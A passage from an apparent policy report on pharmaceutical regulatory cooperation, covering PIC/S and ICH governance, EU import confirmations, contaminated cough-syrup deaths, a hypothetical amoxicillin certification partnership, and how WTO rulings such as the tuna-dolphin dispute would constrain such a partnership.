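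There is a good practical case for automatic updates. A factory that exports may have to satisfy inspectors who work from different editions, and companies have a chance to change the text if they are consulted early, rather than mostly being left to ask for a delay. The objection is about who makes the law. Australia's Parliament gave a minister the power to set manufacturing principles but kept the power to reject them. Under automatic adoption, a committee of foreign and Australian regulators would change the duties of Australian companies, and Parliament would have nothing to vote on unless it repealed the reference. PIC/S decides unanimously, so the TGA could block a change it disliked, but the TGA is the agency that enforces the rules, and its veto would not adequately replace Parliament's.

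Some of the PIC/S guide's text also originates in the EU. PIC/S has an agreement with the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, to keep their two guides consistent. In June 2026, the European Commission published revised rules on the samples that manufacturers keep from each batch. PIC/S adopted its own version on 22 September, and both took effect two days later. Under automatic adoption, a revision like this would become Australian law with no Australian decision after the PIC/S vote. However, experts from PIC/S members, including Australia, sit on the joint drafting groups, so the members also have some influence on the EU text.

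Fixing the edition keeps the final decision in Australia, but the choice is limited. According to an Australian notice to the WTO, reproduced by the trade-rules site TBT WTO Indonesia, Australia is expected as a PIC/S member to adopt and enforce the latest revisions. Parliament can refuse an edition, but if it kept refusing, Australian inspectors would fall behind the standard on which their membership depends. In practice, Parliament controls the timing and the exceptions. That may be enough for a technical text that experts revise every year or two. It would be harder to accept for a guide that decided contested questions, such as how much risk the public should bear.

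### Two related bodies: industry as an author, and five regulators who share their work

Drug companies can comment on PIC/S drafts but have no vote. They have a much larger role in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which regulators and industry associations from the United States, the European Union and Japan founded in 1990. ICH writes technical guidelines on how companies should test, make and document medicines, including one on GMP for active ingredients. Like the PIC/S guide, these guidelines bind a company only once a national regulator adopts them.

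Critics argue that large companies from rich countries helped write rules that their smaller competitors then had to meet, and Rault-Chodankar reviews a body of research that makes this case. Demanding standards require new equipment and specialised staff, which a small generic manufacturer may not be able to afford. Some studies found that many Indian plants closed after India brought in rules close to those of the WHO. But according to the interviews in India, large Indian generic companies have adapted to global rules to get into rich markets, and some smaller firms profit from gaps between the rules and their enforcement. The burden therefore falls hardest on small producers, many of them in poor countries, rather than on poor countries as a whole.

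A reform in 2015 answered part of the criticism. ICH became an association under Swiss law, as PIC/S had done earlier, and opened its membership to regulators from other countries. SBE News, a Nigerian outlet, reports that Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025, bringing ICH to 25 members and 41 observers. A regulator must already apply at least three core guidelines before it can join, so newcomers accept rules they had no vote on. Only regulators give final approval to guidelines, but the founding industry associations kept their seats and still help draft them. Their knowledge of how factories work is useful in drafting, but it is also the reason for the suspicion, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a requirement is there for safety or because the largest firms already meet it.

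The Access Consortium has fewer members and no industry seats. The regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland formed it in 2007, and the United Kingdom began sharing work with them in January 2021, after it left the EU (*MHRA joins Consortium of Regulators* gives the dates). When a company applies to several of the five at once, the regulators can divide up the scientific review of the new drug and read one another's assessments, but each decides for itself whether to license it. *Broader Acceptance of GMP Inspection Reports from PIC/S Countries* reports that the heads of the five agencies have also said they want to rely more on one another's factory inspections.

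This group's membership resembles what Carney has in mind, a handful of middle powers without the United States, China or the EU. It shows that such countries can pool expensive expert work for nearly twenty years without a treaty. But it has never had to impose a shared decision on an unwilling member, so it is weak evidence for the "functional sovereignty" that the Takshashila brief calls for.

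### Where the WHO fits in

The World Health Organization recommended GMP to its member states in 1969, a year before the Convention, and has kept its own GMP texts since. These texts too are only recommendations until national law adopts them. They matter most to countries outside PIC/S, such as India, whose rules follow them closely.

The WHO and PIC/S cooperate more than they compete, and the WHO is a partner organisation of PIC/S. Experts from the WHO, PIC/S and the European Medicines Agency worked on the 2023 rules for sterile medicines, and in October 2026 all three adopted a common document on how to interpret them. Manufacturers of injections therefore get much the same instructions from the WHO as from the smaller PIC/S. Since 2023 the WHO has also published a list of regulators that meet its highest requirements, beginning with those of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland. Other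 countries can use the list to decide whose work to trust, but Taylor (2023), in *Asia-Pacific Roundup*, notes that the choice remains theirs.

PIC/S and the WHO have avoided conflict because PIC/S never claimed authority that the WHO also claimed, and neither can order a factory to do anything. A partnership that wanted to overrule a global body would face more opposition.

### A treaty duty to use someone else's inspection

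The 2026 trade agreement between New Zealand, a PIC/S member, and India, a non-member, restores a little of what the inspectors gave up in 1995. Its *Annex 7B Pharmaceuticals*, published by New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), covers factories in each country that make prescription medicines for the other. If an applicant supplies an inspection report or GMP certificate from a "comparable regulator", the importing country's authority must use it "as appropriate". It must also "normally accept" a comparable regulator's certificate without inspecting the factory first. The authority may still send its own inspectors, but the annex describes this as an exception to normal practice.

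Each side chooses its own comparable regulators and only has to tell the other which they are. New Zealand does not have to list India's regulator. If it lists the FDA, and the FDA has certified a plant in Gujarat, New Zealand must normally accept that certificate, although the United States is not a party to the agreement. The manufacturer avoids a second inspection, and New Zealand avoids sending inspectors to India without having to vouch for Indian states' own factory inspections. If New Zealand lists only PIC/S regulators, their judgement will decide which Indian plants benefit. The annex also asks each side to consider working towards membership of any leading international drug standards bodies it has not yet joined. In practice this request is aimed at India, and PIC/S is an obvious candidate.

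The annex's obligations are real but weak. Most apply only "as appropriate" or subject to each country's own laws, which that country can change. Neither government can take a dispute about the annex to the agreement's arbitration system. If New Zealand inspected every Indian plant anyway, India could complain and raise the matter when the two sides review the annex after five years.

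## Certifying medicine supply chains

A good manufacturing practice (GMP) certificate covers one factory, but the safety of its medicines also depends on ingredient makers, traders and wholesalers whom the factory's inspector may never meet. To certify medicines from raw ingredient to patient, a partnership would have to check four things.

- **The active ingredient**, the substance that treats the illness. A separate chemical plant usually makes it, often in another country.
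- **The excipients**, meaning everything else in the medicine, such as solvents, sweeteners and fillers.
- **Each factory**, including the one that turns the ingredients into tablets or syrup.
- **The path of each pack** from that factory to the pharmacy, where criminals can slip in copies.

The documents that travel with a drug ingredient are weak proof of its origin or quality. *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025), a joint study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Health Organization, describes how a Panamanian government factory made cough syrup in 2006 from Chinese glycerine that had passed through a Chinese trader, a Spanish trader and a local broker. The glycerine came with a certificate of analysis, which lists the maker's test results. Both traders replaced the previous company's name on the certificate with their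 own, and the broker extended the expiry date without testing the glycerine. The glycerine contained 22 per cent diethylene glycol, a poison, and 291 people died.

### The EU's written confirmation

The closest thing to a binding system is the EU's law on falsified medicines, which member states adopted in 2011. Since July 2013, a company may import an active ingredient only if the exporting country's regulator confirms three things in writing:

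- the plant follows manufacturing standards at least equivalent to the EU's;
- the regulator inspects it regularly and strictly, including without warning;
- the regulator will tell the EU without delay if the plant fails.

An Indian plant loses its European customers if its own regulator does not sign a confirmation for its active ingredients. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Requirements for import of active substances (API)* states that an ingredient without this confirmation must not be used in human medicines, including those that a European factory makes only for export.

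A country can ask to be exempted from issuing written confirmations. To qualify under a decision of the European Commission (2012), its rules, inspections and enforcement must protect public health as well as the EU's do. Eleven countries and territories have applied, according to the European Commission's *Importation of active substances*, and nine are on the exempt list: Switzerland, Australia, Japan, the United States, Israel, Brazil, South Korea, Canada and Taiwan. Singapore is not on it because its law makes certification of good manufacturing practice (GMP) voluntary. India and China are not among the applicants, so their regulators have to issue confirmations. Britain's regulator has also had to issue them since the country left the EU, according to the British guidance *Written Confirmations for export to EEA and Northern Ireland of Active Substances*.

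A member state may also waive the confirmation to keep a medicine available, if an EU inspector has already passed the plant. The drafters evidently expected that strict enforcement could cause shortages.

The system depends on the exporting country's regulator, which may also want its industry to grow. Supervision in India varies from state to state. *Reimagining India's Quality Ecosystem*, by Kher, Jauhri and Stutee, warns of private certifiers that issue certificates without adequate audits and laboratories that report tests they never ran. This criticism covers many industries and does not show that India's written confirmations are unreliable, but a partnership with India would need some way to check them.

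Even an honest inspection can miss a danger that nobody is looking for. By July 2018, the confirmation rule had been in force for five years. That month, the European regulator found a probable carcinogen in a Chinese manufacturer's valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, according to *Inside the Fight To Decide How Pure India’s Drugs Need To Be* (Pulla, 2022).

### The code on each pack

The same EU law deals with counterfeits. Since February 2019, manufacturers have had to put a seal and a unique code on most packs of prescription medicine and upload the codes to a database. The pharmacist scans each pack before handing it over, and the database marks its code as used. If a counterfeiter invents a code, the scan finds no match, and if they copy a real one, only the first pack scanned will pass. The European Commission's rules (2016) also require wholesalers to check products at higher risk of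 falsification.

A code identifies a pack but does not show what liquid is inside, so if a licensed factory makes a poisonous syrup and labels it properly, every bottle will scan as genuine. Most medicines sold without a prescription, including common cough syrups, do not carry the code.

### The WHO's voluntary certificate

The WHO set up its certification scheme in 1969 for medicines in international trade. A company asks the exporting country's regulator for a certificate, and the importing country's regulator reads it. The certificate states whether the exporting country has licensed the product for its own market and, if not, why. It also states whether the regulator inspects the factory at suitable intervals and whether the factory follows WHO manufacturing rules. A separate certificate can cover a single batch.

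In DIA Global Forum's *Efficient Regulatory Reliance*, the WHO official Samvel Azatyan says that the certificate helps a small regulator that cannot assess every product itself, but is unnecessary where a country can do its own assessment or already relies on a trusted regulator. He also recalls that under the old paper system anyone could fabricate a certificate, add the WHO's logo and send it by fax. The WHO now recommends electronic certificates, which are harder to forge if the recipient has a system to verify them.

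The scheme does not include outside inspection of the factory or of the regulator that signs the certificate. The *CPP Network Training Toolkit* (2023) from IFPMA, the international association of research-based drug companies, points out that the scheme covers only the maker of the finished medicine, not the plants that supply the ingredients, and that the certificate reflects conditions only at the time it is issued.

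The WHO tried to fill that gap in 2003 with a second scheme, which covered starting materials, including excipients. It recommended that countries license or register traders and brokers, and inspect them. According to UNODC and the WHO, few countries showed interest and none fully put it into practice, perhaps because it would have created more work for poorly funded regulators. The WHO has recently reopened talks on a revised version.

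### The contaminated syrups

Diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol are industrial chemicals used in products such as antifreeze and brake fluid. They are colourless and sweet, much like the propylene glycol and glycerine that drug makers use in syrups, and have often been cheaper. They can destroy the kidneys, and small children are most at risk. Most regulators allow no more than 0.1 per cent in a medicine. UNODC and WHO count at least 25 incidents of contaminated medicine since 1937, with more than 1,300 deaths.

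In The Gambia, 66 children died between July and September 2022 after taking syrups from an Indian manufacturer. India had not licensed these syrups for its own market, and its regulators paid less attention to medicines made only for export. The manufacturer said that the propylene glycol in the syrups came from one of the world's largest producers through a local supplier. The producer denied selling to either company. Nobody along the chain tested the propylene glycol for the poisons diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol. The Gambia imports all its medicines and had no laboratory of its own to test them.

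The contaminated syrups in Indonesia were made in Indonesian factories. UNODC and WHO give 200 deaths in their summary table but about 150 in their detailed account. A local trader whose business was struggling during the pandemic filled drums with ethylene glycol and labelled them as pharmaceutical-grade propylene glycol, using a multinational company's logo downloaded from the internet. A distributor then wrote certificates of analysis without testing the contents. Six manufacturers with GMP certificates used the contents in their syrups, and Indonesia's regulator revoked the certificates afterwards.

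In Uzbekistan, 68 people died, most of them children, after taking syrups from another Indian manufacturer. The importer had paid an official a $33,000 bribe to avoid scrutiny of the product. A court later convicted 23 people, including 19 officials.

The 2025 deaths in India involved Coldrif, a cough syrup sold in Madhya Pradesh. Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026) puts the death toll at 26 children, while Kumar, in the Hindi newspaper Jagran, puts it at 25. Courts are still hearing the criminal cases. Pahwa's *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths* (2026) reports that one of the accused, who received bail in July, is the registered owner of a firm that supplied diethylene glycol.

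Government testing also went wrong at first. *The quality challenge for generic medicines in India* (Abrol, John and Singh, 2026) describes how the national health ministry declared samples of Coldrif free of toxic contaminants, while the state of Tamil Nadu's own tests found an industrial solvent.

### Which check would have caught them

| Check | What it can detect | Effect on the contaminated syrups |
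|---|---|---|
| EU written confirmation | An active-ingredient plant that its own regulator will not vouch for | None, because the poison was in an excipient |
| EU pack code | Copied packs, and packs from a batch under recall | None at first sale, because the packs were genuine; some help with a recall |
| WHO product certificate | A product without a licence at home, or a factory without regular inspection | A possible warning in The Gambia, but no detection of the poison |
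| GMP inspection | Missing tests and unknown suppliers | Possible, if the inspector compared excipient purchases with test records |
| Laboratory test of each drum before use | The poison itself | Would have stopped all four, if done honestly |

Pakistan's experience is the best evidence for the drum test. After inspectors abroad found contaminated Pakistani syrups in 2023, the country's regulator told manufacturers to test every batch of propylene glycol, glycerine and sorbitol. Many small firms lacked the equipment, so a government laboratory in Karachi offered to run the tests at what UNODC and WHO call a reasonable cost. Between January 2024 and March 2025, the regulator issued twelve alerts about contaminated ingredients. One batch was 91 per cent ethylene glycol. When their study appeared, no injuries or deaths from these syrups had been recorded in Pakistan or abroad.

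Requiring the test by law is still not enough. Indian law already required it in 2019, when twelve children in Jammu died from a syrup whose manufacturer had apparently not tested its solvent. That company and its sister firm had received at least 16 warnings about substandard medicines. In China in 2006, a GMP-certified manufacturer noticed that its propylene glycol looked wrong, then wrote a false certificate to keep production on schedule, and 14 patients died. Inspectors therefore have to take their own samples and compare the number of drums a factory bought with the number a laboratory tested. With a duty to share warnings, like the one in the EU confirmation, importers would also have known which companies to avoid.

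The EU's binding system does none of this for imported excipients. EU law leaves each manufacturer to assess the risk of the excipients it uses, and an inspector checks the assessment. A partnership that copied only the written confirmation would not have caught any of these poisonings.

### A safe ingredient can still run out

Quality certificates do not make supply more secure. An active ingredient made in China can pass every test and still not reach Europe because of an export ban or a flood at the plant.

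Indian drug makers depend heavily on Chinese ingredients. According to Abrol and colleagues, China supplied more than 74 per cent of India's imports of bulk drugs and intermediates in the financial year to March 2025, up from a low of about 57 per cent in the preceding decade. Because Indian plants also make some ingredients, this share of imports overstates how much of India's total use comes from China. Abrol and colleagues trace the change to a 2002 policy that encouraged exports to rich countries. Large companies bought cheaper Chinese ingredients to compete there, and Indian production of ingredients shrank. A European hospital that switches from a Chinese supplier to an Indian one may therefore still depend on the same Chinese plant.

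Governments have begun to act separately on medicine supply. In March 2025 the European Commission proposed a Critical Medicines Act to support production in Europe and have public buyers consider reliability of supply as well as price. India has subsidised new ingredient plants since 2020. The EU and India finalised a trade agreement on 27 January 2026. Dasgupta, Krishnan and Gopalakrishnan expect it to make India an alternative to Chinese supply (*EU–India FTA 2026*, 2026). India will be an alternative only for products whose ingredients it also makes.

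Certification could increase dependence on China. If a large Chinese plant can afford the new requirements and a small Indian one cannot, a safety rule will move orders to China. A second source reduces dependence, but somebody has to pay for it through subsidies, stockpiles or purchase commitments like those in the Takshashila brief. A certificate can help by listing the plant behind each production stage, since buyers often cannot tell that two competing brands share one supplier.

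### A worked example: four members and one antibiotic

Suppose India, the EU, Japan and Brazil agreed to certify amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. The EU already exempts Japan and Brazil from providing written confirmations, and both belong to PIC/S, an international network of medicine inspectorates. India has no such exemption and is not a PIC/S member, so much of the scheme's design would depend on how far the other three trusted Indian inspections.

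To make amoxicillin, manufacturers ferment penicillin, convert it into an intermediate and turn that into the finished ingredient. The partnership would inspect and certify the plants for all three stages and the factory that fills the capsules. In India, a national inspector and a state inspector could visit with one from another member country, at least until the other members were willing to rely on Indian reports. Some visits would be unannounced. A Chinese plant that supplied the penicillin could apply on the same terms, but the inspectors would need China's permission to enter. If China refused, the members would have to find another source or accept a gap in the certificate.

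An independent laboratory would test samples from each batch of capsules and from any high-risk excipient. Amoxicillin for children usually comes as a powder to mix with water, so the danger from glycols is lower than in a syrup. If the partnership later added liquid medicines, it would need to have every drum of high-risk excipient tested.

Each member would need a law banning imports of amoxicillin without a valid certificate. Importers would enter the certificate number before a shipment arrived, and customs would hold any shipment without a match in the shared database. If a sample failed testing, the importing country's regulator would block the batch and alert the other members the same day, so that the exporter could not redirect it to another port. The exporter would pay to return or destroy the batch. A serious failure would suspend the plant's certificate until a new inspection.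 Experts from members not involved in the case would hear any appeal quickly. A member facing a shortage could admit a batch from an uncertified plant after testing it, much as the EU can waive its written confirmation requirement. WTO law would limit how far the four members could favour certified countries over others.

If inspection and testing cost $60,000 a year for each capsule factory, one that makes 500 million capsules a year would pay about a hundredth of a cent per capsule. One that makes five million would pay 1.2 cents, which could be a large part of the price of a cheap generic. The charge could instead be proportional to output, like the levy on coal and steel. If these two factories split the $120,000 total this way, each would pay about 0.024 cents per capsule. The small factory's bill would fall to about $1,200, and the large one's would nearly double. Large companies would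 object to subsidising competitors, though they already depend on small companies to make many of their products.

A poor importing country such as The Gambia could use the certificates free of charge without joining. It would still face higher prices if manufacturers passed on the cost, and it would have no vote on the standard. It could also receive medicine that the four members had rejected. Abrol and colleagues note that one Indian factory can make medicines to full GMP standards for Europe and to lower ones for poorly regulated markets. Preventing this would require a certified factory to make its amoxicillin to the same standard for every market. Some cheap supply would then disappear, so the members should help importing countries pay for testing and alternatives, to avoid leaving patients there with part of the cost of making the members' medicine safer.

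### Prices and small firms

Small manufacturers have a strong case against expensive standards. A government survey in 2023 found 7,673 drug-making units in India, almost 88 per cent of them micro, small or medium-sized. Of 288 drug and ingredient makers that the WHO surveyed in 2017, only 120 had their own testing laboratory. India has revised its factory rules to match WHO standards, but has repeatedly given small firms more time to comply. In March 2026, non-compliant factories were still operating alongside compliant ones. Abrol and colleagues report an estimate that nearly 5,000 units could close without another extension.

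Some Indian manufacturers and regulators have also suspected that rich countries use strict purity limits to protect their own companies. Pulla reports that this suspicion contributed to India's rejection of several international impurity standards. The history of those limits only partly supports the suspicion. The experts who set the general threshold of 0.1 per cent for many impurities took it from Canada, where regulators had applied it for years without apparent safety problems. Later toxicology studies supported a related limit on the daily dose. The head of India's pharmacopoeia commission told Pulla in 2022 that the standards represented a scientific consensus. Manufacturers can reasonably question whether every limit is worth its cost, but it is hard to argue against limits on antifreeze in children's medicine on those grounds.

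Abrol and colleagues oppose both further delay and mass closures. They want shared laboratories near clusters of small factories, and strict enforcement of the rule that makes a large company liable for medicines sold under its brand, even when a small firm makes them. In their example of how shared testing can work, a small company called Neurochem asked a public research centre to examine a sample of glycerine that had barely passed the standard test. The centre found significant amounts of both poisons, and other small firms learned of the result by word of mouth.

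Public funding is still small compared with the number of factories that need to improve. India's revised upgrade scheme has approved 103 applications, worth 1.05 billion rupees. A partnership could give small firms loans and several years to rebuild their premises, but it should require the drum test from the first day. The test costs far less than a new factory, and firms that cannot arrange it, even through a public laboratory, should not be allowed to make syrup.

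## Dolphin-safe tuna and the WTO's test of an international standard

The four members in the amoxicillin example would ban a medicine that factories in other countries also make. Most of those countries belong to the WTO, and any that do could complain there that the ban breaks trade rules. The case would depend partly on whether the partnership's standard counted as an international standard. WTO judges set out the test for that in a dispute about tuna labels.

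### What an international standard is worth

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* governs product rules. Under the agreement, a "standard" is voluntary and a "technical regulation" is mandatory. Article 2.4 requires a member that needs a technical regulation to base it on any relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows an international standard and serves one of the aims the agreement names, such as health, safety or national security, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A complaining country can try to prove otherwise.

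Suppose a country requires imported capsules to pass a purity test. If the test comes from an international standard, a foreign government that thinks it excessive has to overcome a presumption in the test's favour. If the country wrote the test itself, there is no such presumption. The foreign government still has to make its case, but the judges will compare the test with milder measures that might protect patients just as well.

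Once a standard counts as international, Article 2.4 requires all 166 WTO members to base their own rules on it or have a good reason not to, even if they had no part in writing it. A body that can issue such standards therefore has some power over countries that never joined it, so the judges had grounds to be strict about which bodies qualify.

The agreement covers goods, not services, so it would apply to a medicine but not directly to an AI model that a company offers online.

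### The label and the dolphin treaty

In the eastern tropical Pacific, tuna often swim beneath dolphins. Fishing crews can catch the tuna by chasing the dolphins and drawing a large net, called a purse seine, around both. American law bars the "dolphin-safe" label on tuna caught this way in any ocean. For large purse-seine vessels in the eastern tropical Pacific, the captain and an observer must certify that the crew did not deliberately net dolphins at any point in the voyage and did not kill or seriously injure any while catching the tuna.

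Mexico's fleet often nets dolphins to catch tuna, and Mexico preferred the definition used under the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program, a regional treaty. That definition allows the label even if the crew chased and netted dolphins, as long as none died or suffered serious injury. The US Secretary of Commerce found that netting was not significantly harming depleted dolphin stocks. Under the US statute, that finding would have made the second certificate sufficient, as under Mexico's preferred definition. American courts overturned the finding because the Secretary had not done the studies the law required and the best available evidence did not support it.

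Mexico began its challenge at the WTO in 2008. The Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, ruled on the case in *United States* (2012). The American government argued that the labelling rules were voluntary, since shops could sell tuna without the label. The judges disagreed, because American law prohibited any mention of dolphins, porpoises or marine mammals on a tin that did not meet its conditions. A company that wanted to say anything about them had to comply. A partnership with an optional certificate could therefore still fall under the agreement if its members' laws stopped everyone without the certificate from calling their products safe.

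### Why an invitation was not enough

Mexico argued that Article 2.4 obliged the United States to base its label on the treaty's definition. The WTO panel that first heard the case accepted that the treaty body was international, although few countries belonged to it. Crowley and Howse explain in *Tuna–Dolphin II* that states from outside the region had once been able to join, but that the period for doing so had ended long before. The panel also thought it was enough that the parties could still invite any state. But it rejected Mexico's claim because Mexico had not proved that the treaty's definition would protect dolphins to the level the United States had chosen.

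The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding that the dolphin treaty's body was international. Under the agreement, an international body is one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. A body that admits countries by invitation can meet this test only if the invitation is a formality that follows automatically once a country expresses interest. The parties to the dolphin treaty decided on each invitation by consensus, so any one of them could keep an applicant out. Mexico's point that no other country had asked to join did not help, because the judges were looking at the rules for joining.

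The judges relied on six principles for developing international standards, which the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade had adopted in 2000. Because every WTO member sits on the committee and it had adopted the principles by consensus, the judges treated them as an agreement among the members on how to read the treaty.

- **Transparency.** The body publishes its plans, drafts and results in time for others to comment.
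- **Openness.** The relevant bodies of all WTO members can join and take part at every stage, without discrimination.
- **Impartiality and consensus.** All of them have a meaningful chance to contribute, and the process does not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions.
- **Effectiveness and relevance.** The standard meets a real regulatory or market need and keeps up with science.
- **Coherence.** The body avoids duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies.
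- **Development.** The body takes account of the obstacles that keep developing countries from taking part.

WTO members must also recognise the body's standard-setting work, which is an easier condition to meet. A body that follows the six principles, or that many countries take part in, has good evidence that it is recognised. A body can qualify even if it has set only one standard and standard-setting is not its main job. The agreement has no fixed list of approved bodies, so a new partnership could qualify if it were open.

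The blog post *Tuna* (2012) objects that the WTO itself would not count as open under this test, and that the judges demanded more of an informal standard than international law demands of a treaty. Taken literally, the first objection is weak, because the test is whether a body is open to WTO members, and they all belong to the WTO already. The second is true, but a treaty binds only the states that accept it, while an international standard creates duties under Article 2.4 for countries that may never have seen a draft. The judges gave much the same reason for doubting that recognition of a standard by those who wrote it would be enough.

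Even PIC/S might not pass the WTO's test, because every existing member must consent to a new one, much as in the dolphin treaty. PIC/S could argue that its members vote on the results of an audit, not on whether they like the applicant. The partnerships in the Takshashila brief could not make that argument, because they would exclude the United States and China while forming. Admitting everyone later would not fix a standard already written, since a body must be open at every stage of the standard's development.

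A closed group can still submit its text to an open body, but it would have to accept that other countries could then change it. The WHO's version of the 2023 rules for sterile medicines, for example, probably has a better claim to be an international standard than the PIC/S version.

### How the United States kept its label

The United States won on the international standard but lost on equal treatment. Article 2.1 requires a member to treat imports from any WTO member no less favourably than its own like products and those of other countries. The judges applied what ASIL, the American Society of International Law, describes as a two-part test, and found that the American rules worsened the competitive position of Mexican tuna and that this reflected discrimination. The rules were strict in the waters where Mexico's fleet fished but did much less about dolphins killed by other fishing methods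 in other oceans.

The American government rewrote the rules in 2013. The Appellate Body found them unfair again in 2015, and the government revised them in March 2016. The Appellate Body upheld the revised rules in December 2018. SeafoodSource's *After a decade, Mexico loses “dolphin-safe” label fight* reports that the body found any harm to Mexico's industry came from a legitimate distinction, matched to the risk to dolphins in each fishery. The ruling prevented Mexico from imposing $163.2 million in retaliatory sanctions on American exports, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *No Mexican Sanctions on U.S. Exports as WTO Ends Dolphin-Safe Tuna Case* (2018).

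The United States never had to adopt the regional definition. *United States Secures Final Win in Tuna / Dolphin-Safe Labeling Dispute with Mexico* (2018), from the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), presents the outcome as confirming what the United States had argued all along. USTR also acknowledges that the WTO had faulted parts of the earlier rules, a finding the US government strongly disputed, and that the government changed the rules in 2016 in response. The government kept its strict standard only after it had dealt more evenly with the risks in other oceans.

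### Defending a ban without the presumption

A closed partnership could expect similar treatment. It may regulate its own market, but each member has to defend the rule on its merits. For example, each would have to justify the amoxicillin ban if Bangladesh, which exports generic medicines, challenged it.

Bangladesh would probably argue first that the ban denied it equal treatment. The ban would almost certainly fail if it excluded Bangladeshi capsules because Bangladesh was not a member, but it could survive if it excluded them because the factory had not passed an inspection, provided the factory could apply for one on the same terms as an Indian factory. Article 5 of the agreement on technical barriers gives foreign suppliers a right to an assessment. Importing countries must not put them behind domestic firms in the queue, and must charge them fees that are fair relative to what domestic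 firms pay. The partnership would therefore have to send inspectors to Bangladesh or accept someone else's inspection.

Bangladesh could also argue under Article 2.2 that the ban restricts trade more than is necessary to protect health. It might propose testing each batch in a laboratory on arrival instead. The partnership could answer that testing a few capsules reveals little about the rest. But it would struggle to defend a rule that the penicillin had to come from a plant inside the partnership, since a plant's location does not make its product purer. Such a rule might make supply more secure, but the members would have to defend it on that ground and show why stockpiles or a second supplier elsewhere would not be enough.

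Bangladesh's third argument could be that the WHO's manufacturing rules are already a relevant international standard and that the partnership should have used them. To succeed, Bangladesh would have to show that the WHO rules achieve the level of protection the members have chosen, as the tuna panel required of Mexico.

The partnership's members would also have to notify other WTO members of the draft rule, consider their comments and normally give exporters reasonable time to adapt. If the partnership agreement itself could significantly affect trade, at least one of the four would have to notify other WTO members of it under Article 10.7. The article encourages the four to discuss similar agreements with outsiders, or ways for outsiders to take part.

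Bangladesh could also bring claims under GATT, which is still part of WTO law. GATT prohibits most import bans and requires most-favoured-nation treatment. The partnership could invoke the general exceptions in Article XX, which permit measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided a country does not apply them as a disguised restriction on trade or discriminate unjustifiably "between countries where the same conditions prevail". A country that relies on an exception must prove that it applies.

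An American ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles failed that condition in 1998. Sabitha and Mavroidis (2021), in *Trading Pharma Goods*, read the ruling to mean that offering some WTO members but not others the chance of an agreement is itself discrimination. The four would be wise to offer Bangladesh serious talks before their ban took effect. They could avoid most of this argument only with a waiver, like those the coal and steel countries obtained and WTO members later granted for certified diamonds.

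### Trusting some countries' certificates and not others'

A partnership based on mutual recognition can also disadvantage manufacturers outside it, who may need a second inspection that their competitors inside avoid. Article 6 of the agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to accept foreign inspection results whenever possible, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure is as reliable as their own. It also encourages them to negotiate recognition agreements. But recognition is a trade advantage, so most-favoured-nation treatment applies to it.

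Sabitha and Mavroidis reconcile the two by asking what the advantage depends on. A country that admits every medicine meeting its standard, wherever it comes from, treats all members equally, even if it trusts some countries' inspectors more than others. Recognition is a judgement about how another regulator will behave, and a government needs grounds for it. Their example is an agreement between the United States and Canada, whose regulators discuss problems before either country legislates. If a third country proved that this agreement breached equal treatment, they expect Article XX would justify the agreement, because few countries could show that the same conditions prevailed between them and the United States.

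No country had challenged a recognition agreement at the WTO when Sabitha and Mavroidis wrote, but they do not take this as proof that all such agreements are lawful. One problem with their defence is that a regulator cannot build a record of cooperation until others cooperate with it, so the countries already inside an agreement could keep pointing to a history that outsiders had no chance to acquire. The shrimp ruling suggests that those countries would at least have to give outsiders that chance.

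The EU's list of countries exempt from written confirmations is a better model, because any exporting country can apply and the EU judges them all by the same test. A partnership that accepted certificates on this basis could turn down many countries without much legal risk, as long as it could show each one what it lacked.

Sabitha and Mavroidis also doubt that countries sign recognition agreements to protect their own industries, because they would cut themselves off from cheaper suppliers year after year. Their reasoning is plausible for the United States and Canada, but it does not fit the drug partnership in the Takshashila brief, whose members would promise to buy from one another's factories even above the world price. A complaining country could cite that promise as evidence that the certificates served an industrial policy.

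### Small agreements inside the WTO

A group that wants a stronger legal basis for its agreement can try to bring it into the WTO. Dimitropoulos (2025), in *Digital Plurilateralism in International Economic Law*, distinguishes two kinds of plurilateral agreement. A closed agreement binds only the members that accept it, but every WTO member has to agree before it can be added to the WTO's rules, so even a member that never intends to join can block it.

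An open agreement among some WTO members usually starts outside the formal framework and needs no consent from the rest. The best-known is the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, whose participants abolished their tariffs on computers and similar goods from all WTO members. They waited until the group covered 90 per cent of world trade in those goods, so that few large exporters could benefit without cutting their own tariffs. The agreement had 28 participants at first and now has 81. A similar deal in 1994 removed duties on many medicines.

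This second method works for tariffs because outsiders only gain from it. A safety standard burdens them, so a partnership cannot expect them to tolerate it as readily.

India and South Africa object to the way groups of members have negotiated new rules since 2017. According to Dimitropoulos, they question whether the results are legal and argue that the process undermines consensus decision-making and weakens the multilateral system. The legal objection is serious because, if the founding agreement requires consensus for a new plurilateral agreement, a group that gets the same result by another route has in effect changed the organisation's constitution by itself. Consensus also gives each country bargaining power. A country that can block a deal on digital trade can ask for movement on farm subsidies in return, but it loses that leverage if the others can go ahead without it.

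Supporters reply that the WTO has largely stopped producing new rules by consensus. Hardwick (2026), in *A Middle Power Agenda for the Global Trading System*, wants middle powers to use agreements that are open to any country that meets the standard and do not discriminate against non-members. Hardwick concedes that joining such agreements is often slow, opaque and expensive, and suggests assessing applicants in batches against published criteria. The International Chamber of Commerce's *What next for plurilateral trade agreements?* (2026) points out that such agreements have existed throughout the history of GATT and the WTO. It proposes open accession and technical assistance to address developing countries' concerns.

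These replies address the exclusion of poor countries better than their lack of a say in writing the rules. A poor country that joins later, with help, still accepts a text that others wrote, as new members of the drug-guideline body ICH do. But the blocking countries do not speak for all developing countries, several of which have chosen to take part. India's position is also in some tension with the proposal that India should found twelve partnerships of its own. The legal objection would not apply to those partnerships, because they would be outside the WTO, but other governments could use India's argument about weakening the multilateral system against India.

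### The e-commerce agreement goes ahead

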